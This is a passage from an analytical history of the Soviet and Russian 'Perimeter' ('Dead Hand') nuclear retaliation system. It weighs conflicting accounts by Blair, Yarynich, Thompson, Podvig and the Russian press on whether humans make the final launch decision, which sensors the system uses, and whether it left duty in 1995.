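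Blair places the sensors at one central bunker, whereas Katayev places them next to the individual command missiles. Blair does not explain what mechanical procedures the small team in the bunker must carry out, or whether it could refuse. If the order cannot leave the bunker unless the team acts, its members can stop the launch, even if their instructions require them to send it. Most readers would still have remembered his phrase "totally automated" rather than the team.

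Blair did not name his Russian sources or the American officials who, he wrote, had corroborated key details. The BDM witnesses all gave their accounts before his article appeared, so they were not repeating it, but he may have spoken to some of the same men. Blair also used the article to argue that both countries should relax the alert status of their weapons, and a frightening description of the Russian system helped his case.

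Blair was just as critical of the United States, which he said had "its own version of the doomsday machine", with less technology and more people authorised to launch. He meant commanders' advance authority to retaliate, which specialists call pre-delegation. The conditions for using it were practically the same as in the Soviet system. But an American commander would judge whether they were met and then decide, whereas in Blair's account Soviet equipment checked them and formed the order. Blair urged the president to revoke the commanders' authority.

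### The reaction in October 1993

Newspapers soon made the system sound more automatic than Blair had. Cornwell (1993), in *Nuclear threat from beyond the grave*, published in the British newspaper The Independent, compared it to the machine in *Dr. Strangelove* and concluded that, if Blair was right, no one in Russia could reverse a sensor's mistake. But in Blair's account, the sensors could have no effect until the General Staff had sent its message, and a team had to be present in the bunker. Cornwell also wrote that the activating instruction would come from the Kremlin instead of the General Staff, which moves the decision from officers to politicians, and he added submarines to the forces that would receive the command missiles' signal.

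The Pentagon declined to comment on the article. Its contractor had obtained Korobushin's statement ten months earlier, though nothing indicates that the Pentagon's spokesmen knew about it.

The story was more alarming because it came a few days after violent political conflict in Moscow and assurances from officials in Washington that Russia's nuclear weapons were in safe hands. Cornwell also reported doubts in the United States about Russia's progress in dismantling warheads and the true size of its arsenal.

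No response from Russian officials at the time is known, and Cornwell does not quote any. Later in the decade, according to the Federation of American Scientists' reference page *Strategic Command and Control*, Russian officials repeatedly denied that the command system for strategic forces was weakening. Their denials concerned the system's reliability and the risk of accidents, and did not confirm or rule out an automatic trigger.

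### Why the accounts conflict

Part of the disagreement is about names. In an interview with Daily Kos (2009), David Hoffman distinguished between the Dead Hand, a fully automatic plan that the Soviets dropped as too risky, and Perimeter, in which duty officers in a bunker remained part of the process. This distinction fits Surikov's account of a trigger that never went into service and explains how Danilevich could say that the missiles existed but the automatic system did not. Korobushin's and Katayev's accounts are harder to reconcile with it, because they described the trigger as part of the system.

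Katayev may have mistaken a plan for a deployed system. According to Surikov, the party secretary in charge of military industry approved the design, but the General Staff rejected it. Katayev's department could have learned of the approval more easily than the rejection. Katayev had also listened to Korobushin six months before his own interview. His details about the block and the local sensors go beyond what Korobushin said then, so he had another source, but that source could have been the design rather than a working system.

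Secrecy inside the Soviet system made such mistakes likely. Danilevich told Hines in 1994 that the General Staff often kept its nuclear planning from the Rocket Forces, the research institutes and the party leadership. He was explaining another disagreement, about limited nuclear strikes. Korobushin was sure the Soviet Union had never studied or rehearsed them, because he had taken part in every nuclear exercise, but Danilevich described an option for firing six missiles at Europe and two at the United States. If Korobushin was wrong about that, he could be wrong about other things outside his field. But missile control was his field, and if Surikov is right, Korobushin had personally advised against the trigger.

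Korobushin may therefore have exaggerated on purpose. He was answering a question about an American plan to attack the Soviet leadership, and his listener worked for the Pentagon. Telling him that retaliation was certain would have been an easy way to discourage such an attack. Four days later, Danilevich admitted that Soviet leaders had threatened for effect to answer a single nuclear weapon with their whole arsenal, when they would actually have met to discuss what to do. There is no direct evidence that Korobushin was bluffing, and the notes may have shortened a more careful answer.

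The dispute continued after the 1990s. Burr and Savranskaya list Steven Zaloga in 2002 and Blair again in 2003 as holding that the system had gone into operation with an automatic trigger. For the mid-1980s, Surikov's account is more convincing than Korobushin's, because Surikov explains who approved the design and who rejected it, and the story does not flatter him. But the command missiles he designed the trigger for went on duty, and a later chief of the General Staff could have reversed Akhromeev's decision.

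## What did Valery Yarynich, who worked on the system, say?

Valery Yarynich, a colonel who served for thirty years in the Strategic Rocket Forces and the General Staff, helped build Perimeter. From the 1990s he wrote and spoke about it under his own name. He said that Perimeter could not start a war by itself, because people in a bunker would take the last step, and he believed that it made a mistaken launch less likely. Much of what Western writers say about the system comes from him, including the conditions in Podvig's account under which a reserve command post may act.

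Yarynich's main work is *C3: Nuclear Command, Control, Cooperation*, published in 2003 by the Center for Defense Information, an American research group. "C3" normally stands for command, control and communications. Yarynich, who died in 2012, replaced "communications" with "cooperation", which fits his belief that knowledge about nuclear command makes everyone safer. He also left an unpublished manuscript from 1996, *C3: Overcoming Nonsense*. In *C3*, a short note on an arms control blog, Dill (2015) says that Bruce Blair lent her research centre a copy of the 2003 book, which she and her colleagues scanned and put online in full.

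### What he knew and why he talked

In March 2009 Yarynich, then 72, met the journalist Nicholas Thompson in a restaurant in Washington. In *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, an article for *Wired* magazine, Thompson (2009) describes him glancing over his shoulder and whispering. Yarynich worried that talking about Perimeter put him in danger. Thompson thought he might be right, and mentions a Soviet official who died in a fall down a staircase after speaking to Americans about the system. But Thompson doesn't name the official or give any evidence that someone pushed him.

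Other veterans were less willing to talk. When Thompson met Vladimir Dvorkin, another former Rocket Forces official, in Moscow that February, the interview ended almost as soon as Thompson brought up the subject. Alexander Zheleznyakov, who had worked in the Soviet space programme, and Vitaly Tsygichko, a defence adviser, both confirmed to Thompson that the system existed. He quotes neither of them on what happens in the bunker and relies on Yarynich for that account.

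Yarynich had good access to the 1980s design but admitted that his knowledge of later equipment was limited. When Thompson asked about the launch button, Yarynich replied that it might now be a key or some other secure switch, but he wasn't sure because Russia kept upgrading the system. Thompson also doesn't mention him serving on a duty crew. He is therefore a strong witness on what the designers intended, but a weaker one on how officers trained or what orders they had.

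Yarynich was also proud of his work. "The Perimeter system is very, very nice," he told Thompson, who noticed the pride and pressed him on the dangers. Yarynich had helped build the system, so he had a reason to call it safe. But he readily said what he didn't know, and he did not exaggerate how certain retaliation would be. General Korobushin may have exaggerated this when he spoke to the Pentagon's interviewer in 1992.

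### Permission first, then two conditions

Podvig draws on Yarynich's book for all three conditions that a reserve command post must meet: prior permission from the leadership, loss of contact with it, and nuclear explosions on the country's territory.

Podvig and Yarynich use the term "preliminary command" differently. Podvig uses it for a combination of two things that Yarynich kept separate, a "permission" and a "direct command". Yarynich used it for an order that only raises readiness. From here on, the term has Podvig's meaning unless the text says otherwise.

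The leaders can give their permission only while they are alive and able to communicate. An earthquake or broken cable cannot produce that permission, though a false alarm from the early-warning system might lead them to give it. People or instruments at the post have to establish whether contact has been lost and whether nuclear explosions have occurred, and an accident could mislead them.

If an attack killed the leaders before they gave permission, the reserve post would have no authority to act, however many explosions its sensors detected. Soviet leaders therefore still had to decide quickly, but Perimeter made the decision easier because they could permit a later launch instead of ordering an immediate one.

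Thompson presents the same logic as four if/then steps. If a high official has switched the system on, it checks whether its seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors show a nuclear explosion. If they do, it checks whether any link to the General Staff's war room still works. If none does, the person on duty in the bunker has authority to launch and decides whether to use it.

Thompson's version differs from Podvig's on what counts as lost contact. In Thompson's, contact is lost when the line to the General Staff goes dead. In Podvig's reconstruction, the post has to establish that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post are lost. If the war room were gone but the president was still on the line from somewhere else, Podvig's stricter test would hold the crew back, while Thompson's could let them act while the president was still deciding.

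Thompson also describes authority as passing to the bunker when the last link fails, as if the machine transferred it. In Podvig's account, the leaders have already granted that authority, subject to conditions, though the practical result may be the same.

### How long does the system wait?

Thompson writes that if the sensors have registered an explosion but a link to the General Staff still works, the system waits. If some time passes without further signs of attack, it shuts down, on the assumption that officials are alive to give orders. He estimates that the wait is "likely" between 15 minutes and an hour, but doesn't attribute this to anyone. In a radio interview carried by KPBS, he didn't mention the wait and said that the system would shut off once it could reach the defence ministry.

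Podvig's reconstruction contains no such timer. The nearest parallel is the rejected automatic scheme, which would have launched missiles unless a stop order arrived in time. With Thompson's timer, nothing is launched if nothing more happens. If he describes the rule correctly, the designers made sure that the passing of time alone could never lead to a launch. But the timer has no named source, so this is much less certain than the three conditions.

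### The people in the bunker

Thompson and David Hoffman both published accounts of Perimeter in 2009 that say people in a bunker make the final decision. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both journalists may well have learned about the bunker from Yarynich. Hoffman knew Yarynich's story well enough to write an article about him after his death. Blair may not be an independent source either. He and Yarynich had both been writing about the system since 1993, and Blair never named the Russian sources for his first article, so Yarynich could have been one of them.

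Hoffman uses the name "Dead Hand" only for the abandoned automatic plan, but Thompson also uses it for Perimeter. He first writes that Perimeter guaranteed an automatic response, in which sensors would detect an attack and a counterattack would follow. He mentions the person in the bunker only much later, so someone who read just the first few paragraphs would think the system needed no human, though Yarynich said the Soviet Union never built such a system.

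Yarynich insisted to Thompson that before 1985 Soviet designers had produced several systems that could have retaliated with no human involvement, and that the high command had rejected them all. He thus agreed with Surikov and Danilevich among the Pentagon's witnesses, and his account also fits Belyakov's 1985 complaint.

The number of people in the bunker is less clear. Hoffman refers to officers in the plural, and Blair described a small team. Thompson writes of "whoever was on duty", who might be a senior minister sent there during the crisis or a 25-year-old fresh from the military academy. On the radio he described this person only as "some junior official in a bunker". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American campaign group, later wrote that the decision would rest with "a single man" who had a launch button. Yarynich's own words suggest a group. He said that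 after explosions and a complete loss of communications, "the people in this facility can—I would like to underline can—launch". The idea of a lone officer seems to come from Thompson, who asked what Yarynich would do if he were alone in the bunker.

The number of officers matters for safety because if two or three all have to act, any of them can stop the launch, and they can argue about the decision. A single officer has only the instruments and his orders to go on. But neither Yarynich's remarks to Thompson nor Podvig's use of Yarynich's book shows whether one member of a crew could block the others.

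The word Yarynich underlined, "can," is ambiguous. It could mean that the crew is free to refuse to launch, or only that it has the technical means and the authority to launch, while its orders tell it to do so. Yarynich was answering a question about accidents and wanted to reassure Thompson, so he probably meant the first. However, Podvig cites Yarynich's book repeatedly and still describes the crew's freedom to decide as unknown, so the book probably does not set out the crew's standing orders.

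Thompson suggested that anyone in the officer's position would launch. The officer would be underground, with every sign that an enemy had just destroyed his country and everyone he knew, and he would have a checklist, which soldiers train to follow. Yarynich shook his head and said, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

Yarynich's answer is honest but doesn't help his case much. If he had described a procedure for deciding, such as a second source to consult or a set time for discussion, the human check would have looked like part of the design. Instead, it depends on what one person would feel able to do during a nuclear attack. Thompson's article contrasts Perimeter with the American aircraft that carried crews authorised to retaliate, which he thinks relied more on people and less on machines. By his own account, though, people took the last step in both systems. The systems differed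 in who established that the country was under attack.

### Does Perimeter make leaders less hasty?

Yarynich's main argument for the system concerns the minutes before any bomb lands. In December 1983 the United States deployed Pershing II missiles in West Germany. According to Thompson, Soviet planners assumed they would then have only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar alarm and the first impact. In that time, the leaders might have to judge whether the radar had detected missiles or a flock of geese, or had malfunctioned. If they believed an attack would destroy their ability to retaliate, they would be under pressure to fire on a doubtful signal.

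With Perimeter, Soviet leaders could switch the system on and wait. If the alarm was false, there would be no explosions and the system would stand down. If it was real, the explosions would confirm it, and someone would still be able to retaliate. A nuclear explosion at home is far easier to confirm than a missile launch on another continent. Yarynich told Thompson that the Soviet Union had the system to avoid a tragic mistake. On this view, it built Perimeter to deter its own leaders. Zheleznyakov gave much the same explanation and said that the certainty of revenge would "cool down all these hotheads and extremists".

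The argument is a better account of how the system could be useful than of why it was built. Work on the command missile began because of fears of jamming, nine years before the first Pershing II reached Germany. Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme, which Thompson also describes as a cause of Soviet alarm, dates from 1983, when the command missile had already finished its flight tests. These later events may have made Perimeter more valuable to the leadership or hurried its last stages, but they cannot have been the reason work on it began.

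Podvig's research also suggests that Soviet leaders were under less pressure than Thompson supposes. Since they planned to ride out an attack, they did not think they had to launch their missiles early to avoid losing them. They wanted to be sure of hitting a fairly small number of targets and could accept heavy losses. Podvig cites a Soviet document in which the military expected only about 15 per cent of its mobile launchers to survive an attack and still counted on them to destroy 80 targets in the United States.

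But surviving missiles are useless if the state cannot order them to fire, and on this point Yarynich's argument holds up well. The people who have to carry out a plan to wait will find it credible only if they believe that the order will get through after their deaths, and Perimeter was one way to ensure that. Podvig agrees that the leaders could put off the decision until they had proof of an attack, but he credits the whole command system, with its many channels and reserve posts, rather than Perimeter alone.

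There is little evidence that Perimeter calmed anyone. Neither Yarynich nor Zheleznyakov, as Thompson quotes them, names a leader who felt less need to hurry because the system existed, or a crisis in which someone switched it on and waited. Guy Raz, who interviewed Thompson for the radio, also doubted the theory, because the United States had publicised its missile defence plans as a deterrent and he found it odd that the Soviet Union had not done the same with Perimeter. Thompson replied that the Soviets thought about deterrence very differently, which mostly leaves the secrecy unexplained. He still concluded that the system had made the world safer overall.

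### The risks that waiting creates

Another kind of mistake is possible while the system is switched on. Thompson asked Yarynich what would happen if a computer virus, an earthquake, a reactor meltdown and a power failure together caused the system to register, wrongly, that war had begun. An earthquake would register on seismic sensors and a meltdown on radiation sensors, while the virus or the power failure could cut the link to Moscow. Using several kinds of sensor protects against any one of these accidents, but less so when one event causes several of them. A severe earthquake, for example, could damage a reactor and bring down power and telephone lines.

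Yarynich replied that even then there would be at least one human hand to prevent disaster. That is a fair answer for an earthquake, because officers who felt the ground move might think of other causes. It is less convincing if a nuclear weapon has exploded by accident or an enemy has fired only one, a case Thompson did not raise. Surviving leaders might choose not to retaliate for a single explosion, as Gennady Khromov believed Soviet leaders would have done. The crew of a reserve post would see a real explosion and a dead communications line but could not ask what had happened, so launching could be a catastrophic mistake even though all the conditions were met.

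Switching the system on therefore reduces one danger but creates another. The leaders are less likely to fire because of a false radar signal, but while their permission stands, a few people underground could fire because of a misread situation. Whether switching it on is worthwhile depends on how often each kind of error would occur and how freely the crew may refuse to fire. There have been several false warnings of attack and no known accident that met all three conditions, so switching it on probably made sense for the Soviet Union in a short crisis. The case for it would be weaker in a long crisis, with permission in force for days and communications already failing.

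Yarynich also told Thompson that the system removed "unique responsibility" from senior politicians and military men. He meant this as praise, because no leader would have to decide the fate of the world in ten minutes. However, the system shifts that responsibility to people who are less prepared for it, know less about the crisis and cannot telephone the enemy.

### The order that almost everyone ignored

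Yarynich's book is also the source of the story about the false order of the mid-1970s. About thirty command centres received the order, and only one division carried it out. Podvig retells the story, along with that of Petrov's handling of the satellite alarm, as an example of operators acting reasonably.

The officers who ignored the message could weigh it against the calm of peacetime, and their ordinary lines of communication presumably still worked. In his question about the bunker, Thompson assumes that trained officers always follow a checklist, and the episode is still good evidence against that.

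The episode is less reassuring about Perimeter, because the officers who ignored the order belonged to the ordinary chain of command, which Perimeter's command missiles bypass. No division commander would be there to doubt a launch order. A planner who cared most about guaranteeing retaliation could even have seen the episode as an argument for Perimeter, since it showed that many officers might disregard an order they thought was mistaken.

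A reserve post would also have fewer people checking. In the 1970s, a mistake by one centre out of thirty raised the readiness of one division, but a mistake by one crew at a reserve post could launch every surviving missile that can receive the signal. If each group of officers were as likely to make a mistake as those in Yarynich's story, about one in thirty, the risk would be tolerable for an order to raise readiness but frightening for an order to launch. One incident isn't enough to estimate the real chance in a bunker. It could be higher, because the crew would have no calm world outside to compare with the instruments, or lower, because everyone would understand what was at stake.

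### The case for telling people

Yarynich wanted governments to talk about Perimeter openly. Specialists already knew about it by 2009, and IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* called it an open secret since 1993. But many of the people who might have to manage a crisis did not know about it. George Shultz, the American secretary of state for most of Reagan's presidency, told Thompson that he had never heard of it. Neither had Yuli Kvitsinsky, who led Soviet arms negotiators when the system was being built. When Thompson described it to James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, Woolsey said he hoped to God that the Soviets had been more sensible than that.

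Yarynich gave two reasons for ending the silence. First, he believed as a general principle that knowledge about nuclear command makes mistakes less likely. Second, Perimeter could steady Soviet leaders while it was secret, but he thought it could also deter a future enemy who knew about it. Russia and the United States had recently quarrelled over the war in Georgia, and he expected more crises.

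Thompson reports that the Soviet military had kept quiet about the system partly because it feared the Americans would find a way to disable it. Western governments might not have believed an announcement anyway. Podvig points out that they were sceptical when the Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, and he suspects they would have received an explanation of Soviet command procedures the same way.

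Yarynich's two reasons also partly conflict. Knowing that the officers in the bunker can refuse to launch would reassure people who fear an accidental war, but it makes retaliation seem less certain to someone planning to kill the Russian leadership in a first strike. The threat should still deter, because no sane attacker would risk his country on the chance that the officers would refuse. But a government describing Perimeter to frighten an enemy has a motive to leave the officers out, whereas Yarynich had a motive to mention them because he was trying to reassure people.

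Blair agreed with Yarynich about openness, but Yarynich thought Perimeter could still be useful, while Blair saw Russia's refusal to retire it as one more sign that both countries had kept too many missiles ready to fire. Podvig took a calmer view at the time and called it "just another cog in the machine". Thompson notes that in 2009 neither Blair nor anyone else in the United States had up-to-date information about its condition. Even Yarynich, who had helped build it, was no longer sure what the crew would have to press.

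## What did the Russian press and treaty records add, and was the system switched off in 1995?

Russian newspapers and institute histories have added a good deal about Perimeter's missiles, factories and tests, but very little about who decides to launch. Some accounts describe a machine that decides by itself, but they name nobody who saw one and take much of their wording from one another or from American articles. The claim that Russia switched the system off in June 1995 probably began as a statement about a single type of command missile.

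### A colonel in Komsomolskaya Pravda

Mikhail Timoshenko, a retired colonel, wrote about Perimeter and the nuclear briefcase in the daily Komsomolskaya Pravda, apparently while Dmitry Medvedev was president (2008 to 2012). A blog on Russian defence policy published an English summary of his article and a later post, *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*

Timoshenko wrote that work on Perimeter began at the design bureau of the Leningrad Polytechnic Institute, at the same time as work on Kazbek, the ordinary command system. In his account, Perimeter's main feature was that it assessed the situation and made decisions independently. It contained a component named "Dead Hand". If its sensors reliably confirmed a massive nuclear strike and the system lost contact with the main command posts of the Strategic Rocket Forces, several command missiles would take off and broadcast the launch codes.

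He added that many conditions could block the system, but the summary does not list them. If lack of permission from the leadership was one of them, he was describing automatic mode. Otherwise, the Perimeter he described was more independent than the one any of the Pentagon's witnesses or Valery Yarynich described.

It isn't clear how Timoshenko could have known. According to a biographical entry, *Timoshenko Mikhail Vladimirovich*, he graduated from a military engineering academy in 1970 as a specialist in telemechanics, the remote control of equipment. In the 1980s and 1990s he served in the 12th Main Directorate of the Ministry of Defence, which looks after nuclear warheads. He could therefore understand a system like Perimeter, but command missiles carry no warheads, so his job gave him no obvious reason to deal with them. The blogger guessed that he had some first-hand experience but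 found none mentioned in the article.

Timoshenko's account of how the secret came out seems to rest on general reading. He dated the New York Times article to 3 October, five days too early. He also wrote that the Americans learned of Perimeter from one of its developers in 1993, but American intelligence had tracked the November 1984 test, and General Korobushin had told a Pentagon contractor about the command missiles in December 1992.

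### The designers' histories

The people who built the command missile also wrote about it, and they had better access to the hardware than any other Russian authors writing about Perimeter. The missilery.info account is based on three books: a 2004 history of Yuzhnoye, which designed the missile; a 2004 history of KBSM, a St Petersburg bureau that worked on the launchers; and a 1999 reference work on Russian strategic missiles. According to a catalogue entry by the Borys Paton State Polytechnic Museum, *Книга "Призваны временем. Ракеты и космические аппараты конструкторского бюро "Южное", 2004* (2024), a large group of the bureau's scientists and leading designers wrote the Yuzhnoye history, which covers 1954 to 1999.

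In their version, the Leningrad bureau has a smaller part than in Timoshenko's. Yuzhnoye adapted the missile, the Leningrad engineers designed the radio equipment in its nose, and the Strela factory in Orenburg built the nose section. At least eight other organisations took part. Engineers in Kharkov, at the weapons laboratory in Arzamas and at the Novaya Zemlya test site tested the equipment against the effects of nuclear explosions. It kept working at higher levels than the Ministry of Defence had specified.

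*System "Perimeter"*, an anonymous article on a military website, describes a gyrocompass and an optical instrument on the missile that determined and stored its direction, so that it could still fly the right way after a nuclear explosion near its silo. The article also describes receivers at the command posts of missile divisions and regiments. These were connected directly to the launch equipment and could carry out the order even if everyone at the post was dead. That removes the fifth decision point, at which crews turn their keys, but does not establish who sent the order.

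missilery.info does not mention sensors that detect an attack, or a machine that decides. In its account, the command missile only passes on orders from above. The omission proves little by itself, because engineers who designed a missile or a silo did not need to know what would trigger the launch. But it means that the Russian writers with the best knowledge of the equipment give Timoshenko's independent machine no support.

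In November 2018 the news agency Interfax-AVN described another arrangement, partly quoting a 2016 book in a series on Russian weapons. In this version Perimeter belonged to a larger system code-named "Link". In a crisis, three Il-86 aircraft without passenger windows would carry the supreme commander, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Each aircraft could trail an eight-kilometre antenna and order the missiles to launch after the underground posts were destroyed, while Il-76 aircraft relayed the order to distant regions and submarines. The command missiles were another channel for sending the order. This design depends on somebody alive in the air to give the order, and the agency's description doesn't mention sensors.

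### What the state press told RBC's readers

In January 2026 the business news outlet RBC published an explainer about Perimeter by Yesina. Its history of the system begins with Bruce Blair's 1993 article in an American newspaper. The later parts come largely from Rossiyskaya Gazeta and the state news agency RIA Novosti.

Rossiyskaya Gazeta, as Есина retells it, described two ways Perimeter could start a retaliatory strike. It could activate itself, bypassing Kazbek, when it detected many powerful sources of ionising and electromagnetic radiation together with seismic shocks in the same area. The leadership could also switch it on by hand after an early warning. If no order to stand down arrived within a certain time, it would launch the missiles automatically.

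The manual version closely matches the early plan that Soviet planners rejected, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*. Rossiyskaya Gazeta may have known that Russia later revived the plan, but it more likely presented an abandoned plan as a working feature, since Yesin's retelling doesn't mention a revival or anyone who could have known of one.

In RIA Novosti's version, Perimeter contacts the General Staff after detecting signs of a nuclear strike. If the General Staff calls off the response, the system goes back to monitoring. If nobody answers, it tries Kazbek, and if it gets no response there either, Perimeter's software itself decides to strike. This resembles the if/then steps that Nicholas Thompson published in *Wired*, but without the official who switches the system on and the person in the bunker who makes the final decision.

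These accounts also disagree about the ordinary launch procedure, which is better known. In Timoshenko's scenario, any one of the three briefcase holders can press the button. Ryabikhin says a launch requires codes from at least two briefcases, while Yesina, citing the state agency TASS, says all three must confirm. Such disagreement about how many people it takes to launch through Kazbek makes the newspaper accounts weak evidence on whether Perimeter needs anyone at all.

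The choice of adjective is not a reliable guide either, because RBC's explainer calls Perimeter "automated" in its first lines but later describes software making the decision. Svetlana Tsygankova also used "automated" in a September 2026 article for the history magazine Rodina, which belongs to the same group as Rossiyskaya Gazeta. Her definition of the system repeats RBC's almost word for word, so she probably copied it from RBC or from a text they both used. RBC had relied on Rossiyskaya Gazeta, so Rodina may have been repeating some of its own group's material.

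### Where the sensors come from

Nearly every popular account of Perimeter claims that sensors would detect nuclear explosions. The list of sensors varies from one account to another, so one can trace who borrowed from whom.

| Account | Signs of an attack | Who or what then orders the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, 1992 | Light, radioactivity, blast pressure | Nobody has to push a button |
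| Katayev, June 1993 | Light, seismic shock, radiation, air density | Sensors, once the centre has removed a block |
| Surikov, September 1993 | Light, seismic shock, radiation | Sensors, in a design the General Staff rejected |
| Blair, October 1993 | Nuclear explosions nearby | Equipment, with a small team doing mechanical steps |
| Thompson, from Yarynich, 2009 | Seismic shock, radiation, air pressure | People in a bunker |
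| Timoshenko, about 2008 to 2012 | Unspecified sensors | The system |
| *System "Perimeter"*, after 2011 | Seismic shock, radiation, air pressure, electromagnetic radiation | Software in one passage, people in another |
| Rossiyskaya Gazeta, retold by Есина | Seismic shock, ionising and electromagnetic radiation | The system |

Korobushin, Katayev and Surikov all told the Pentagon's interviewer about light sensors, but Thompson's list and the later Russian ones don't include them. *System "Perimeter"* gives the same three sensors as Thompson and cites *Wired* for what happens in the bunker, though it calls Yarynich Vladimir instead of Valery. Its anonymous author very probably took the list from *Wired* too. In that case, the information went from a Russian colonel to an American magazine and then back to Russia, and both lists come from one witness.

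The claim about electromagnetic sensors does not come from Thompson, and no witness supports it. It makes technical sense, because a nuclear explosion produces a strong electromagnetic pulse and an earthquake does not. A system that required both a pulse and a seismic shock at the same place would be less likely to be triggered by the chain of accidents that Thompson put to Yarynich. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's wording, as Есина gives it, is very close to a passage in the anonymous *System "Perimeter"*, and it isn't clear which came first. *System "Perimeter"* introduces the passage by admitting that open sources contain no reliable information about Perimeter and that what follows is an assumption from indirect evidence. RBC's explainer presents the same idea as fact.

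Something similar may have happened with artificial intelligence. In the same speculative passage, the anonymous author describes a "complex software complex" created with artificial intelligence that monitors the amount of traffic on military radio frequencies and receives telemetry from the missile posts. Ryabikhin's unconfirmed report describes very similar software.

*System "Perimeter"* also contradicts itself. It first says that the autonomous software orders the launch of the command missiles, but later, following *Wired*, says that the system passes the right to decide to whoever is in the command bunker. This mistake is easy to make when combining existing texts, but unlikely from someone who had worked with the equipment.

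The sensors may still be real, since the Pentagon's witnesses described them before any press article appeared. But the Russian press has not added another witness, and it mostly does not address whether the trigger ever went into service.

### What left duty in June 1995?

Timoshenko wrote that Russia took the system off combat duty in June 1995 as part of START I, at the insistence of its American "friends". The blogger who summarised the article put a question mark after this claim. START I, a treaty signed in July 1991 and in force from December 1994, required Washington and Moscow to cut their long-range nuclear forces.

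missilery.info gives the same month and the same treaty but makes a narrower claim. There, the thing that left duty was the "command missile system", after more than ten years of service. That fits the silo missile that entered service in January 1985. The site also notes that new systems with the same purpose later replaced it, and names two of them, Barrier and Granit. Timoshenko, or whoever he was reading, could easily have turned the end of the missile into the end of Perimeter, because the missile and the whole system had the same name.

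*System "Perimeter"* shows how the confusion could arise, since it contains both versions. One paragraph says that a modernised system went on duty in December 1990 and came off it in June 1995. A later paragraph says that the original silo missile's service ended in June 1995, and that the modernised version, Perimeter-RC, is a separate weapon that uses the mobile Topol and began duty with a regiment of the 8th missile division in December 1990. The article also misdates the signing of START I to June 1995, so it is a poor guide to the treaty.

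The retirement of the ordinary missiles supports the narrower claim. The first command missile was a version of the SS-17, and according to armscontrol.ru's *The Russian Strategic Forces*, Russia had dismantled all its SS-17s by the beginning of 1996. If the command version left duty in June 1995, it was retired at about the same time as the other SS-17s. START I assigned each missile type a fixed number of warheads, whatever an individual missile carried. An old SS-17 with a transmitter therefore probably counted as much against Russia's treaty limits as one with warheads, and Russia needed no special American demand to retire it.

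This argument holds only if the missile was an SS-17. Yesin gives its index as 15A30, which belongs to the SS-19, and that missile stayed in service after 1996, according to armscontrol.ru. But a rival bureau near Moscow designed the SS-19, so the government would have had little reason to ask Yuzhnoye to rebuild it.

The histories may also stop in 1995 because they are about Yuzhnoye's missiles. They would record the retirement of Yuzhnoye's command missile but could leave out a successor built by another organization. Yuzhnoye was in Ukraine, which had been independent since 1991, and a Moscow institute designed the Topol.

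A complete shutdown would also have been odd at that time. Blair wrote in October 1993 that Russia was spending lavishly to modernise the system. Timoshenko himself said that Kazbek reached the end of its service life in the same year, when most of the factories that had made its electronics were in other countries and hardly anyone still understood it fully. A government with an ageing main system had good reason to keep its backup. A shutdown is still possible because budgets were short in the 1990s, but in 2011 Komsomolskaya Pravda itself published the Rocket Forces commander's confirmation that Perimeter was on duty.

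### The regiment at Yurya

The 8th missile division is based at Yurya, in the Kirov region. When the two sides prepared START I, it had 45 mobile Topol missiles (SS-25 in the treaty) in five regiments of nine. Under the treaty, Russia and the United States exchanged data twice a year on the number and location of their missiles. These declarations are official disclosures that Russia had no propaganda reason to make.

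Podvig (2006) found in the July 2006 data that the Rocket Forces were still withdrawing Topols from Yurya, eleven years after the supposed shutdown. START I had therefore not closed the base, but this is not direct evidence about Perimeter. Most of these missiles carried warheads, and a command missile among them would have looked like any other Topol in the tables.

The change in 2007 is more informative. Russia listed Yurya as a test site that year and, until the treaty's last data exchange in 2009, declared nine "non-deployed" SS-25 missiles there. One regiment normally has nine missiles. Four of the five regimental bases fell into disuse, but the fifth, home of the 76th regiment, stayed active, and the division received a new commander in 2010. A test site does not usually need a missile division. Command missiles would explain the arrangement well, because missiles at a test site did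 not count as deployed, and Russia would not have wanted to use up part of its warhead allowance on missiles that carried no warheads.

The treaty declarations never list these missiles as command missiles, so that identification comes from other sources. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Table 2 Nuclear Notebook Russian nuclear forces March 2020* (2020) lists one SS-25 regiment at Yurya that carries no warheads and serves as a backup transmitter of launch codes. The table gives no source for this, and it may rely on the same Russian reports and specialist discussions as other accounts. Still, the identification explains both the unusual declaration and the survival of a single regiment, and no other explanation so far accounts for both.

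The treaty record therefore suggests that Russia retired an old silo missile in 1995 and kept command missiles on the newer Topol. It is less clear whether those Topols stayed on duty without a break. The anonymous article is the only source for their starting date of December 1990, but the date is plausible because the Soviet Union needed to replace Gorn, the earlier mobile command missile. Gorn used the Pioneer, and a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles required the Soviet Union to destroy all its Pioneers by the middle of 1991. Between 1995 and 2007, however, the declarations would look the same whether a regiment's command missiles were working or had stood idle for several years.

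## What did the Rocket Forces commander confirm in 2011?

In December 2011 General Sergei Karakayev told the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda that Perimeter still existed and was on combat duty. He added that its missiles could deliver a launch order to launchers that had not received it by other means. He did not say who or what would issue that order. In an English version of the interview, he says the command may come from "the system, not people", but this probably distorts his remark about the missiles.

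### Two versions of one answer

The fuller version of the quotation appears in *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă” a Rusiei*, an article in the Romanian daily Adevărul. The shorter version comes from an article Yuri Nosovsky wrote in February 2017 for Pravda.Ru, a private website separate from Komsomolskaya Pravda. The human rights organisation Equipo Nizkor reposted it as *Russia's secret shield* (2017). Nosovsky attributes the quotation only to an interview with "a Russian publication" five years earlier, but the speaker, the date and the order of the sentences all match.

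| Part of the answer | Adevărul's version | Pravda.Ru's version |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Perimeter exists today as well | Perimeter exists |
| Readiness | In combat service | On alert |
| When it would be used | In a retaliatory strike, if the order cannot get through to some launchers | In a retaliatory strike |
| Where the order comes from | Perimeter's missiles | "The system, not people" |

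Both versions are translations, so only the Russian text could settle the exact wording, but Adevărul's is much more likely to be faithful. It includes a specific technical condition, the failure to reach some of the launchers, which a translator is unlikely to have invented. It also matches the design histories, in which engineers built the command missile to get orders past jamming and broken lines. The Pravda.Ru version could easily be a shortened form of Adevărul's, with "from the missiles of the system" reduced to "from the system". But Adevărul's version has nothing like "not people", so a writer or translator probably added those words to explain what he thought the general meant.

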